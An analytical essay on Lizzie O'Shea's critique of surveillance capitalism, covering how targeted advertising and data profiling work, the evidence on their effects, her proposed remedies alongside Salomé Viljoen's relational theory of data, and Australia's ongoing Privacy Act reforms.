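# Lizzie O'Shea's critique of surveillance capitalism and the data economy

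## The advertising-funded internet and O'Shea's objection to it

Lizzie O'Shea is an Australian lawyer and writer who argues that companies that profit from personal data have taken over the power to define who people are, which people ought to hold themselves. She criticises the data economy, made up of businesses that collect, combine, trade and profit from information about people. Advertising pays for a large part of it. According to ZNetwork's *Mark Zuckerberg's dilemma*, Google and Facebook give their services away in return for the right to extract and make money from users' personal information, and their actual customers are advertisers. O'Shea calls this surveillance capitalism, which in short means making a profit by monitoring people's behaviour. Most readers know the term from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, but O'Shea uses it more loosely than Zuboff, whose meaning is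 narrower and more technical. O'Shea also uses the still broader term "technology capitalism".

O'Shea came to the subject from public interest litigation, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Lizzie O'Shea* profile. She was a founding board member of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian group that campaigns for human rights online, and succeeded its first chair, Tim Singleton Norton, in 2020, according to the group's *Annual Report 2020*. Her book *Future Histories* (O'Shea, 2019), published in May 2019, borrows the literary critic Van Wyck Brooks's idea of a "usable past", a history that people select and arrange to help them argue for a particular future. It therefore discusses the Paris Commune alongside technology billionaires, and policing on London's docks alongside digital surveillance. O'Shea acknowledges that she is selective, and says she wants to start a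 conversation and make the case for democratic control of technology rather than write a definitive history. Because the book uses history to make an argument, evidence about how advertising markets behave has to come from other sources.

### How targeted advertising works

Targeted advertising is chosen for a person using data that companies have collected or inferred about them. In *Fanon and (digital) self-determination*, an extract from the book, O'Shea (2019) lists some ordinary things people do online, such as looking up embarrassing conditions on health sites, applying for loans, and perhaps missing a payment or two. Suppose one person reads about an illness one evening and misses a loan repayment a month later.

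The health page carries code from companies other than its publisher. Some of that code stores a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, in the person's browser. A tracking pixel, an invisible image, sends an advertising company the address of the page. The person can delete cookies, but this doesn't prevent fingerprinting, which combines features of the device, such as its screen size, fonts and browser version, into a signature that few other devices share. Privacy International objects to fingerprinting in *What is digital fingerprinting* because the technique leaves people without control over how companies collect the information.

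Companies then join records from different places under one identifier, often an email address or a phone's advertising number. *Protecting against advertising technology* (2026), by the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes the result as an individual profile that companies, governments and others can buy or otherwise obtain. The record of the missed payment comes from the lender, which may report it to a credit bureau and may upload a customer list to an advertising platform to reach some borrowers and exclude others. One profile can therefore include both the illness and the debt, though the person never told an advertiser about either.

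Software guesses at what the collected data doesn't show about a person. Privacy International's *The companies in control of our secret identities* describes companies using data from many sources to assume personality traits and predict behaviour, then selling the profile on. Software might label someone who reads three articles about a symptom "probably has this condition", and someone who misses a payment "short of money". These labels stay even if the person was reading on behalf of a parent, or the payment failed because a bank card had expired.

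When the person next opens a news site, the publisher offers its empty advertising space on an exchange, where advertisers' software bids for it in what Warzel's *The Internet's Original Sin* calls split-second auctions. Google runs a similar auction for each search. Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (2021) credits the design to Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who wanted to turn advertising into a commodity with its own market, and notes that Google acts for both buyer and seller. Because Google earned money only when somebody clicked, it had a strong reason to predict clicks well. In simplified form, the value of showing an advertisement is the price per click multiplied by the chance of a click. A debt adviser paying $2 with a 1% chance is worth 2 cents to the seller, and a payday lender paying $1 with a 3% chance is worth 3 cents. The payday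 lender wins despite its lower price because this particular person is judged more likely to click its advertisement.

An advertiser wants to know whether its advertisement increased sales. A tracking pixel on its order page reports each purchase to the platform, which matches purchases to people who saw the advertisement. This method overstates the advertisement's effect because some of those people would have bought anyway. A better test withholds the advertisement from a random group and counts the extra sales among everyone else. The platform also records in each person's profile whether they clicked, and uses this to make its next prediction.

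O'Shea calls the picture that builds up in this way an abstract identity. She also borrows the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's phrase "digital doppelgangers" for the algorithmically matched doubles that follow people around online, reminding them of what they have done and steering them towards more of it.

The double determines at least which offers a person sees, and it may also affect their next loan. Rosamond (2016), in a thesis on character in the age of big data, examined credit-scoring methods sold on the claim that they reveal a borrower's "true character". Lenders' use of such data varies, and credit law in many countries restricts it, so a bank does not necessarily know which health pages a customer reads. The sale of health-related data is documented, however. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *Europe’s Cookie Law Is Really a Law About Surveillance*, recalls that in 2022 a reporter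 paid $160 for a week of location data covering visits to more than 600 clinics of Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health provider. The data showed which areas groups of visitors had travelled from, how long they stayed and where they went next. The broker stopped selling that dataset after the story appeared, but the wider trade in location data continued.

### O'Shea's objections

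O'Shea made the case against the advertising-funded internet in the Guardian in March 2018, just after a whistleblower revealed that data on about 50 million Facebook users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In *Time to cut ties with the digital oligarchs and rewire the web*, O'Shea (2018) attacked Facebook for doing "pathetically little" when it found out. She also argued that across the web "the advertising-supported model has demanded its payout", and that people's experience was getting worse as a result. The scandal is slightly awkward evidence for that argument, because the data left Facebook through a personality quiz app, which could also collect information about its users' friends, and not through the advertising auction. The scandal and the advertising model are connected by Facebook's interest in gathering so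 much data in the first place.

The book goes deeper than the article, objecting that the data mining industry generates and fixes people's abstract identities for them. O'Shea draws on the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon, who described finding that other people's stereotypes had already settled his identity. On this view, even a perfectly accurate profile is objectionable. If the person in the example really is ill and broke, companies have still decided what those facts mean and where they will count.

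Banks, employers and neighbours seem always to have formed pictures of people without asking, so the objection has to rest on what is different now, mostly that the picture is hidden and hard to contest. *Targeted online*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, observes that people often cannot work out why an advertiser has targeted them. Opting out is possible but laborious. Open Rights Group's *Profiling by Proxy* (2025) describes how the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll took legal action against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in Britain, where people have an absolute right to refuse direct marketing. Meta settled in March 2025 by agreeing to stop using O'Carroll's data for targeted advertising. Thousands of people have since made the same request, and Open Rights Group says Meta is not respecting their rights.

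O'Shea also objects to how companies use the profiles. Central stores of data let them draw conclusions about people and use those conclusions for what she calls "segregated marketing", in which different groups see different offers. Open Rights Group's *Bad Ads* describes how Meta categorises people into "types" and sells advertisers the attention of each type. O'Shea compares segregated marketing to redlining, the practice by which American banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, usually Black ones. With segregated marketing, someone who missed a payment might see an ad for a payday lender and never learn that a nearby credit union had a cheaper loan.

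There is good experimental evidence for this claim. Ali, Sapiezynski, Bogen and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought job advertisements on Facebook and gave all of them the same target audience. Facebook's delivery system showed the advertisements for lumber work to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female, and those for taxi work to one that was 75% Black. The researchers had not asked for these differences, which came from the system's predictions about who would respond.

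O'Shea's objection about online space belongs to the second chapter of *Future Histories*, "An Internet Built around Consumption Is a Bad Place to Live", whose subtitle in the Verso (2021) edition refers to cityscapes imagined by Sigmund Freud and Jane Jacobs. Freud pictured a Rome in which every building from every period still stood, as an analogy for a mind that loses nothing. Jacobs, an American writer on cities, defended the life of the pavement, which Brownstein (2016), in *Mapping Rome’s Pasts from Piranesi to Freud and Back*, describes as a "vibrant ballet" of neighbours, markets and delivery people. Both images can be applied to the data economy, though the comparisons here are an interpretation and not a report of O'Shea's text. A user's profile is a little like Freud's Rome, because it keeps a search from ten years ago alongside yesterday's shopping. Jacobs's street is a place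 where strangers meet without anybody having matched them first.

O'Shea argues in the chapter that if the internet is a place and not a service, sorting people by abstract identity "causes fragmentation and distance between people". Shared public space begins to vanish, and people end up in separate worlds that share a location only in name. Herbert's review, *'Future Histories' explores how the past informs our digital future*, quotes her as saying that surveillance capitalism uses the desire for "convenience and connection as bait".

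The blogger Bix disputes this passage in *What 'Single Collective Experience'?* (2020), arguing that there was never a shared public space to lose. He spent his early years online on Usenet, chat channels and a bulletin board called MindVox, while others used AOL or GeoCities. A boundary 2 review of *Lurking*, Joanne McNeil's history of internet users, similarly describes early communities such as Echo, LatinoLink and Café los Negroes, each serving its own subculture. Bix adds that Instagram and Twitter gave people more common ground than anything since the heyday of Usenet, which had far fewer users.

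Bix is right about the history, and O'Shea's mistake is awkward in a book about using the past well. But her objection doesn't depend on there having been a golden age. People chose to join LatinoLink, whereas nobody chooses to be put in the category "short of money". Who sorts people, and for what purpose, has changed. Bix would probably accept that version of the objection, as he dislikes marketing companies' abstractions of people as much as O'Shea does.

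Her remaining objection is to what the advertising model rewards. In a 2026 interview with Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, O'Shea called personal information "the raw material of the business model" and blamed its loose collection for businesses that put engagement first and make money from polarising, extremist and false content. *Disinformation is part and parcel of social media's business model* (Diaz Ruiz, 2023) cites marketing research finding that content which stirs awe, anger or anxiety is more likely to spread. Platforms earn more the longer people stay, so a false post that holds attention earns as much as a true one.

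This gives platforms a motive, but it does not show how much false content the motive produces. Tracking is also only part of the explanation. A tabloid or television channel with no data on individuals still profits from outrage, because it too sells attention. Limits on personal data would make each minute of attention less valuable to advertisers, but platforms would still have a reason to seek it.

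In the same interview, O'Shea extended the charge to artificial intelligence, an industry she described as built on "years of exploitation of personal information" and on the centralisation of power in technology companies. She mentioned it in passing as an example of systems that have become more opaque since she wrote the book. The charge fits Google and Meta best, since advertising income paid for their AI research. It fits less well elsewhere, because language models learn largely from text that developers gathered from the web. That text includes much that people wrote about themselves, but it differs from the browsing and purchase records that advertising trackers collect.

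### Does the targeting work?

The best evidence is that advertisers get real value from tracking data, so companies have less reason to abandon tracking on their own. Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and colleagues (2022), a team that included a Meta researcher, ran the experiments reported in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*. They compared advertisements that Meta delivered using data from outside its platforms, such as purchases on an advertiser's own site, with advertisements it delivered without that data, and used people who saw no advertisement as the baseline. The median cost of gaining one extra customer was $43.88 with the outside data and would rise 37% to $60.19 without it. In both cases Meta still had data on everything people did on Facebook and Instagram, so the figure does not measure the value of tracking as a whole.

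Publishers may see much less of the benefit. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) analysed millions of advertising transactions from one week at a large American media company. After adjusting for other differences, it found that a publisher earned only about 4% more, or roughly $0.00008 per advertisement, when the visitor's cookie was available. Other estimates are far higher. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for about 52% less than comparable ones. Both studies compared existing sales instead of assigning tracking at random, so neither figure is conclusive. The argument that tracking pays for journalism depends a good deal on which is closer to the truth.

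None of this shows that targeting changes minds. An advertiser can save money just by finding people who were already close to buying. Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, argued in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that the industry oversells its powers, and that fraud and unseen advertisements weaken the market. Warzel puts the fraud at $52 billion in 2020 alone. On this view, critics who describe irresistible manipulation are repeating the industry's sales pitch. In politics, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, mostly on advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. They reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* that an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The effect also varied little from one kind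 of viewer to another, which leaves less to gain from targeting. These results are a reason to doubt that Cambridge Analytica swung an election, whatever it did with the data.

Some of O'Shea's claims do depend on targeted advertising being persuasive. She defines autonomy partly as freedom from manipulation by "covert influences", and describes digital doubles as "channeling us into a particular future". If most targeted advertisements barely influence anyone, these claims are weaker, at least when applied to advertising.

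O'Shea's complaint about identity holds even if targeted advertising persuades few people. Companies hold and trade the file on a person's illness whether or not that person ever buys anything, and poor inferences strengthen the complaint because the person has to live with an inaccurate digital double. Her objection to segregated marketing also holds. The Facebook job experiment measured who saw an advertisement, and a woman who never sees the lumber job has lost something even if the advertisement would have persuaded almost nobody. Her point about engagement requires only that advertisers keep paying for attention, which they do, although the amount of harm depends on how false and polarising posts affect their readers. Her argument about shared space would fail if people turned out to see mostly the same things.

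## Privacy as collective self-determination

An obvious response to companies that profile people is to give those companies less data. O'Shea begins there in the ninth chapter of *Future Histories*, which Verso lists as "We Need Digital Self-Determination, Not Just Privacy". She wants far more people to use encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and Tor, which passes internet traffic through a chain of computers so that no single one can identify both the sender and the destination. She asks technologists to teach these tools "with empathy and humility".

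But she thinks such tools protect only a small part of the freedom people ought to have. Someone can encrypt every message and still have to apply for a loan under their own name. Hardly anyone is in the position of Edward Snowden, whom the world's largest intelligence agencies pursued when he leaked their documents. Most people have ordinary business to do, much of it requires giving up some privacy, and the tools are awkward to use. Many conclude that surveillance is harmless or only concerns people with something to hide, and O'Shea says that privacy then "gets depoliticized".

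O'Shea also doesn't expect people to solve the problem by staying offline. Companies impose their terms of service without negotiating with users, so for her this "is not a consumer choice problem". That is a bit too sweeping, since switching to a browser that blocks trackers is easy and plenty of people have done it. The claim is much stronger for services that are useful because everybody else uses them. If a child's football club organises everything in a Facebook group, a parent who refuses Facebook's terms will miss the matches.

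Even individuals who protect their privacy with encrypted messaging apps depend on the outcome of political campaigns. In a speech published as *A guide for defending encryption* (O'Shea, 2019), she described a campaign against Australian powers to make companies break encryption. Digital Rights Watch gathered 15,000 public submissions, and the campaigners recruited unions, welfare organisations and health charities as well as cryptographers. They lost, though O'Shea says they briefly broke the main parties' agreement on national security.

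O'Shea redefines privacy as a right to self-determination, which includes secrecy and anonymity but also autonomy, the freedom to act without others' control or hidden manipulation. She traces self-determination from the American Declaration of Independence to the anti-colonial movements of the twentieth century. In international law this right belongs to peoples. German law has a separate right of "informational self-determination", which Germany's constitutional court recognised in 1983 and which belongs to individuals. O'Shea wants both, so that people can define their own identities and also organise together and redesign the systems they use. She says nationhood matters less online and speaks of "a kind of cyberpunk internationalism", an appealing idea that leaves open who counts as a "people" there and who gets to vote.

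### What O'Shea takes from Fanon

Frantz Fanon was a psychiatrist from the French colony of Martinique who joined the Algerian struggle for independence. O'Shea's objection to profiling clearly draws on his account of having an identity imposed from outside. She also takes from him an example of people reversing that process. Before the war, Fanon wrote, Algerians regarded radio as part of the colonial order. Once the revolution began, they made their own news, and radio carried it cheaply to a population in which few could read. Radio now helped them define themselves. O'Shea thinks people could do something similar with digital platforms.

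This example is imperfect because a radio set does not collect data on its listener. Algerians could change what radio meant by tuning to a different station, whereas a Facebook user who posts revolutionary news still supplies Facebook with data. The revolutionaries also needed their own transmitters. So the example supports building new infrastructure better than it supports making good use of what already exists, and O'Shea does go on to argue for new infrastructure.

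A more serious objection is that the comparison trivialises colonialism, since being tracked by online advertisers is nothing like living under French rule in Algeria. O'Shea anticipates this in *Frantz Fanon Against Facebook* (O'Shea, 2019), where she writes that having one's mind colonised "is not comparable to the gravity, violence, and horrors of actual colonization", or to living in a deeply racist society. She defends her use of Fanon by arguing that people apply Marx and Freud well outside their own time and place, and that taking Fanon seriously means doing the same for him.

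That deals with the charge of moral equivalence, but the cases still differ. Fanon suffered partly because he knew how white people saw him and began to see himself that way. Many people never learn what is in their advertising profile, so it can't affect them in quite the same way, although it can still determine what they are offered. Speaking of "our" colonised minds also obscures who is worst affected. When Facebook's system sent taxi job advertisements to a mostly Black audience, it was sorting people by racial categories that colonial racism had helped to create. Fanon is more useful to O'Shea on who has the power to classify people than on how it feels to be classified.

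### Why individual consent fails

O'Shea's case against consent is mainly about bargaining power. The American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen makes a stronger case in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Viljoen argues that companies collect data chiefly to learn how people resemble one another, so one person's data affects others who never agreed to anything.

One of Viljoen's examples is a woman called Amy, who is in the first three months of pregnancy. A company might learn this from her fertility app, or might infer it with 95% confidence from features she shares with people known to be pregnant. Suppose, to make the case harder, that Amy uses no such app and has no social media account. The details that follow are invented, but the method is ordinary:

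1. Thirty of Amy's friends and relatives install a messaging app and let it read their phone contacts. Every list contains Amy's number, so the company can match the lists and work out her name and her social circle.
2. Two people who have just saved her number are a midwife and the organiser of an antenatal class.
3. Thousands of other users have agreed to share health information with the company. Among those with a similar pattern of contacts, 95 in every 100 were pregnant.
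4. The company labels Amy "probably pregnant" and sells the label to a shop that already has her phone number.

Nobody asked for Amy's consent. Her friends agreed to share their own contact lists, and the other users agreed to share their own health records. If one friend had refused, 29 lists would still have contained her number, and the estimate would barely have changed if one of the thousands of users had refused. A single refusal does almost no harm to the company, so no individual can bargain for better terms. The Cambridge Analytica affair worked partly in this way. Viljoen reports that 270,000 people installed the personality quiz and that Cambridge Analytica obtained about 87 million profiles, or roughly 320 for each person who had agreed.

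Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company collecting their data "vertical" and the relations among people linked by that data "horizontal." In another of her examples, Adam, a former gang member, willingly posts photographs of his tattoos and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company trains software on the pictures, and police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam has no complaint, and paying him or giving him a right to withdraw would not help Ben.

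This supports O'Shea's claim that privacy is a collective matter, but the two writers disagree about what is wrong with the data economy. O'Shea's main complaint is that data companies take away people's power to define themselves. Viljoen's is that data can create or worsen unequal relations between groups, and she sees the damage to self-definition as at most part of the problem. O'Shea comes closer to this view when she compares segregated marketing to redlining, but her remedies mostly concern the vertical relation. Amy's case is a good test of those remedies.

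### Four remedies

O'Shea first demands that everyone be able to see what companies and governments know about them and "have the power to alter" it, which she describes as a right to meet one's digital doppelganger. A company would have to show people the records it holds on them, the inferences it has drawn and how it uses this information. This would help someone wrongly labelled "short of money" because their bank card had expired. It would help Amy less, because her label is correct. She would want to delete it, and the company could recreate it with the same model. The power to alter records would also need limits, or borrowers could erase loans they had failed to repay.

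O'Shea hopes that disclosure would also help to enforce laws against discrimination, as campaigners against redlining did. But the American campaigners relied heavily on a 1975 federal law that made lenders publish where they were making home loans. Neighbourhood groups used this information to show that whole districts were not getting loans, which no borrower could have discovered from their own file. A woman who never sees an advertisement for lumber work likewise needs figures on who did see it.

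The second remedy is to make companies information fiduciaries, an idea O'Shea takes from the American law professor Jack Balkin. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, whom the law requires to put a client's interests first. Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, applies the term to anyone who takes on special duties over information because of their relationship with another person. These duties are confidentiality, care and loyalty. On a strict reading, a platform that knew a user was in debt could not use that knowledge to steer them towards a ruinous loan.

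The best-known attack on the idea is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen doubt that a company can be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders and its income comes from advertisers. They also reject the comparison with doctors, because a doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to treat them, but Facebook could run a communications network without tracking people across the web. In *Symposium*, a summary of their article, Khan and Pozen add that clients of a real fiduciary understand the basic terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it uses data to classify their interests.

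Their deeper worry is that the proposal would replace stronger measures. Balkin and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain had suggested in 2016 that companies could volunteer to be fiduciaries and in return escape many state privacy laws. Pozen told the interviewer Andy Fitch that this was "a raw deal for the public", and pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg had shown interest in the idea. Pozen would rather treat large platforms like public utilities and data collection like pollution, with taxes on collecting and keeping data, and liability for "spills".

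Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to users are fully consistent with duties to shareholders and would transform existing business models. He also said the model was no substitute for competition law. The law professor Andrew Tuch defends him on the first point in the LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, arguing that the company itself would owe the duty to users and its directors would have to make it comply. This seems right. Directors can't let a company break environmental law just because polluting is profitable, and a duty to users would bind them in the same way.

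Khan and Pozen's remaining criticism concerns how strict the duty would be. If loyalty rules out advertising based on surveillance, it is a radical reform and needs the political strength that radical reforms require. A weaker duty might only make the existing business look respectable. This criticism applies less to O'Shea's proposal than to the 2016 bargain, because she adds a ban on selling data and calls the new legal relationship only a "first step". Balkin's later version also offers Amy some protection, because it covers anyone whose data a company collects, including people who are not its users, and the duties "run with the data" to whoever receives it next. Ben is harder to cover, because the software that identified him learned from Adam's pictures.

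O'Shea's third remedy would ban companies from selling third parties the data people give them, even if the terms of service allowed it. She argues that a doctor could not lawfully sell medical information even if the patient consented. This overstates American law, because federal health privacy rules allow the sale of identifiable records if the patient signs an authorisation. There is still a good reason for a rule that nobody can waive. If people could sign the protection away, every service would ask them to, and they would again be agreeing to terms they never read.

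The ban would hurt data brokers most and close one route by which governments obtain data. Viljoen describes how American immigration authorities bought access to location data drawn from games and weather apps, when they might have needed a warrant to demand it from the app companies directly. O'Shea says such a measure "could strike at the heart of surveillance capitalism's business model", but this is doubtful for the largest companies, because Google and Meta mostly keep their data and sell advertisers the chance to reach people. A shop that sends its purchase records to Meta through a tracking pixel isn't exactly selling them either. The ban would have to cover sharing and internal use as well as sale to affect the largest companies. A ban on sale alone might even help them, since smaller rivals that have to buy data would lose their supply.

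The fourth remedy is to store data differently. O'Shea's main example is Solid, a project started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Each person chooses a server and keeps their data there in a "pod", which O'Shea compares to a post office box. An app asks permission to read particular items, such as an address or a list of friends, and the owner can later refuse further access. O'Shea also mentions Freedom Box, a router that runs open software, and Diaspora, a social network spread over many independently run servers.

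Solid is still in use in 2026, but mostly among developers and in a few public services. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that Berners-Lee co-founded, took over its stewardship in 2024, and the government of Flanders in Belgium has supported using pods to share official documents. The big social networks still keep their users' data on their own servers. O'Shea had warned that such projects would struggle to attract money and users. She also argued that they threaten company profits and state surveillance, so better engineering would not be enough to spread them.

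Her argument that decentralisation improves security is weaker. She cites the WannaCry worm, which hit nearly a quarter of a million computers in over 150 countries, as a warning about centralised data. But WannaCry spread between machines that lacked a Windows security update, and millions of badly maintained home servers could be infected in the same way. She also suggests using blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, to keep medical records verifiable. This is hard to reconcile with her demand that people be able to alter what is recorded about them.

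The bigger problem is that pods seem to bring back the consumer choice O'Shea has just rejected. She says a person could use Solid to "create their own personalized terms of service". Yet an employer's recruitment app could refuse applicants who don't open their pods, and a company that has read the data may be able to keep a copy. Viljoen puts Solid among proposals that treat data as individual property, and Solid doesn't help Amy, whose details were in her friends' pods. Pods would be useful in a system with rules about what companies may ask for, but without those rules they mainly give people more permission requests to deal with.

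### Citizenship and the commons

Two other chapters of *Future Histories* suggest what the missing collective part of self-determination might involve. The seventh, "Digital Citizenship Is a Collective Endeavor", turns to Thomas Paine, the radical writer of the American and French revolutions. Blackwell's synopsis says O'Shea asks whether Paine's ideas about economic redistribution could guide debates over equal digital access. In *Agrarian Justice*, Paine argued that the earth had originally belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the community compensation. He proposed taxing inheritances to pay each person £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50, as a right, not as charity.

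Paine's principle works better for data if the public has a claim on decisions as well as on income. People affected by a system would then have a say in it whether or not their own data went into it. Some American politicians have suggested sending everybody a cheque, but Viljoen's objection to paying Adam applies here too, because the money would not stop anyone from using the data against Ben.

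The eleventh chapter is titled "Protect the Digital Commons!: Socialize the Cows". The cows probably allude to the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 parable, in which herders sharing a pasture keep adding animals until they ruin it. O'Shea's subtitle suggests sharing the herd, since each herder overgrazes only because the profit from an extra cow is private, whereas Hardin's readers often conclude that somebody should own the pasture. On this interpretation, opening the web to everyone is not enough if a few companies own the systems that make money from it.

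Viljoen describes in more detail what common control might involve. A water company might record every household's water use and sell what it learns to advertisers and insurers, while a public authority in a drought-prone city might collect the same data to share out scarce water fairly. A rule based on individual consent treats the two alike, and lets households opt out of the second as easily as the first. Viljoen would judge them by their purpose and by whether the people affected had a real part in setting it, and might even allow the authority to make collection compulsory. She suggests statistical agencies and public libraries as models, because they have long experience of keeping information confidential and strictly limiting its use.

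O'Shea would probably find compulsory collection hard to accept. She distrusts the state almost as much as the companies, and calls it a mistake to rely on the benevolence of either. Yet a court has to enforce a fiduciary duty, and a legislature has to pass a ban on sales. Her answer is for social movements in workplaces, schools and the streets to demand democratic control of technology. One reader, in online notes on the book, agrees with the sentiment but asks "who is we?" and what exactly the movements should demand, while granting that each chapter offers some broad policy ideas. The encryption campaign shows who "we" might be when there is a bill to oppose. But somebody has to run a water authority's database every week, and O'Shea says less about how the public would control that person.

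## Australian privacy reform as a test of the argument

O'Shea and Digital Rights Watch have also campaigned to reform Australia's Privacy Act 1988. The reform is a good test of her argument because a statute has to specify details that a book can leave open, such as which companies owe a duty and whether the duty applies only after someone complains.

### The Act and its first update

The Act originally covered federal government agencies, and Parliament extended it to larger private businesses only from 2001. It now centres on thirteen Australian Privacy Principles on how organisations collect, use, disclose and protect personal information. People can ask to see what an organisation holds on them and have errors corrected, so Australians already have part of what O'Shea calls a right to meet one's digital doppelganger. They have no general right to have accurate records deleted. Most businesses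 with a turnover of $3 million or less are exempt.

Parliament passed a first round of amendments in late 2024. In *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, Ford lists a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, a duty to disclose automated decisions, stronger powers for the regulator (the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, or OAIC), and approval for it to write a Children's Online Privacy Code.

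The right to sue, a tort, took effect in June 2025. It covers intrusions, such as secretly filming someone at home, and misuse of personal information. The person suing does not have to prove financial loss, but must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the invasion must have been serious and either intentional or reckless. The court also weighs privacy against other public interests, such as free expression. A company that loses a million customers' records through ordinary carelessness would probably not be liable, which helps to explain why O'Shea still wants a wider right to sue for "privacy harms".

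The new powers let the regulator act without waiting for a victim. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) reports that in 2026 the regulator checked the privacy policies of about 60 businesses that collect information in person, such as pharmacies and car rental firms, and found that a significant proportion did not comply. A business whose policy lacks required content now faces a penalty of up to $66,000, even if nobody has complained. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under these powers.

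The rule on automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026. An organisation that uses software to make or materially inform decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests will have to say so in its privacy policy, and list the kinds of information and decisions involved. A borrower could learn that a lender uses such software, but not why the lender turned them down. It is also unclear whether choosing who sees a job advertisement counts as a decision with a significant effect.

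O'Shea told York that the 2024 package amounted to "a few small changes". She strongly objects to one part of the package, a new criminal offence of doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to menace or harass them. She thinks the offence is so broad that governments could use it against activists, particularly those campaigning over Gaza.

### Restricting the raw material

O'Shea likes the children's code much better. The draft she discussed with York would apply to any online service that children might use, and would change how consent works as a child grows up. If a parent refused permission for something a child wanted to do, for example, the service might have to tell the child. The 2024 amendments gave the regulator until 10 December 2026 to put the code in place.

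She would go further and forbid companies to profit from children's data, telling York that she doesn't think "any targeted advertising is justified". That remark comes in a passage about children, so it isn't evidence that she wants to ban targeted advertising to adults. For everyone, she wants:

- a right to have personal information deleted;
- a right to sue over privacy harms;
- better rules on consent;
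- a better definition of personal information.

She notes that Australians have fewer such rights than Californians, and certainly fewer than Europeans.

If personal information is the raw material of the business, as O'Shea argues, limits on collecting it should affect everything companies make from it, including polarising and false content. She prefers such limits to government orders to remove content. A regulator that removes misinformation has to decide what is false, and O'Shea fears that vague grounds such as protecting "political stability" would lead to censorship. Limits on data do not require that judgement, because a regulator can stop a company from using a person's medical history without assessing what that person posts.

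This is a good argument about which method to choose, but it is little guide to how much harm the method would prevent, since platforms would still sell attention. Privacy rules can also affect speech indirectly, because publishers that depend on tracking would have less money to pay reporters. How much less is unclear, because the studies of publishers' revenue disagree widely.

Her ban on exploiting children's data would also be hard to apply, because a company would have to know which users are children, and O'Shea opposes age checks as a privacy violation in themselves. The easiest solution is to give adults the same protection, which she recommends. She says the code has shown that "all people should be enjoying this kind of protection".

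### The second round

The government published the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 as a draft on 31 August. Consultation closed on 18 September, and *Privacy Reform* (2026), from the Attorney-General's Department, describes the bill as "subject to further consideration by government". Attorney-General Michelle Rowland expected a parliamentary committee to review it and hoped it would pass within 12 months, according to Information Age's *Australians to gain 'right to erasure' under privacy reforms* (2026). Businesses were still discussing it as a draft in late November, so the changes described below are not yet law.

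Its most important rule for advertising would require companies to get a person's consent before trading in their personal information. Rijo (2026), in *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels*, explains that a company would be trading if it disclosed information for money "or other consideration", or for direct marketing. The government's consultation paper gives cookies and pixels in automated advertising as an example. A shop that sends its purchase records to Meta through a tracking pixel would therefore need its customers' consent, even though Meta pays nothing for the records. The rule would close the gap in O'Shea's proposed ban on selling data.

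The rule has an exception for sending data to a processor, a company that handles it only on documented instructions from someone else. This exception would make the rule much weaker if the final law defined processors broadly enough to include advertising platforms that use the data to improve their own predictions.

The draft would also make consent harder to obtain. Consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. Lyn Nicholson, a lawyer at Holding Redlich, says in LawFuel's *Australia Law* (2026) that pre-ticked boxes and bundled consents are unlikely to meet this standard. Location data precise to 500 metres would become sensitive information. A broker selling records of visits to clinics, as one did in the United States, would find it harder to argue that the records were only coordinates.

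The draft would also require companies to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, even when a person has signed a consent form. In *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the announcement from the Attorney-General’s portfolio, Rowland said that companies could no longer justify using information "for purposes Australians would never expect". Ford expects the test to consider how sensitive the information is, the risk of harm, and whether the use is proportionate to its purpose.

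These rules would help Amy, the pregnant woman whom a company identified from her friends' contact lists, more than any of the remedies in *Future Histories*. The label "probably pregnant" is about her, so the company would need her consent, not her friends', to sell it. If the company kept the label and used it to sell advertising space, it would not be trading the label, but the fair and reasonable test could still apply. This assumes that the law treats an inference as personal information. The government says the term can include behavioural information, and the review behind the draft recommended expressly covering inferences.

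The right to erasure would do less for Amy. It would cover platforms with annual revenue above $500 million or more than 2.5 million monthly users, and each person would have to ask each platform. The Greens told Information Age that this would reach only "a tiny fraction" of the companies that collect Australians' data. Amy doesn't know which company has labelled her, and it may be too small for the rule to apply. The right poses little danger to journalism because it would not apply to media organisations' news articles, according to SBS News' *The online privacy change that could give Australians more control* (2026).

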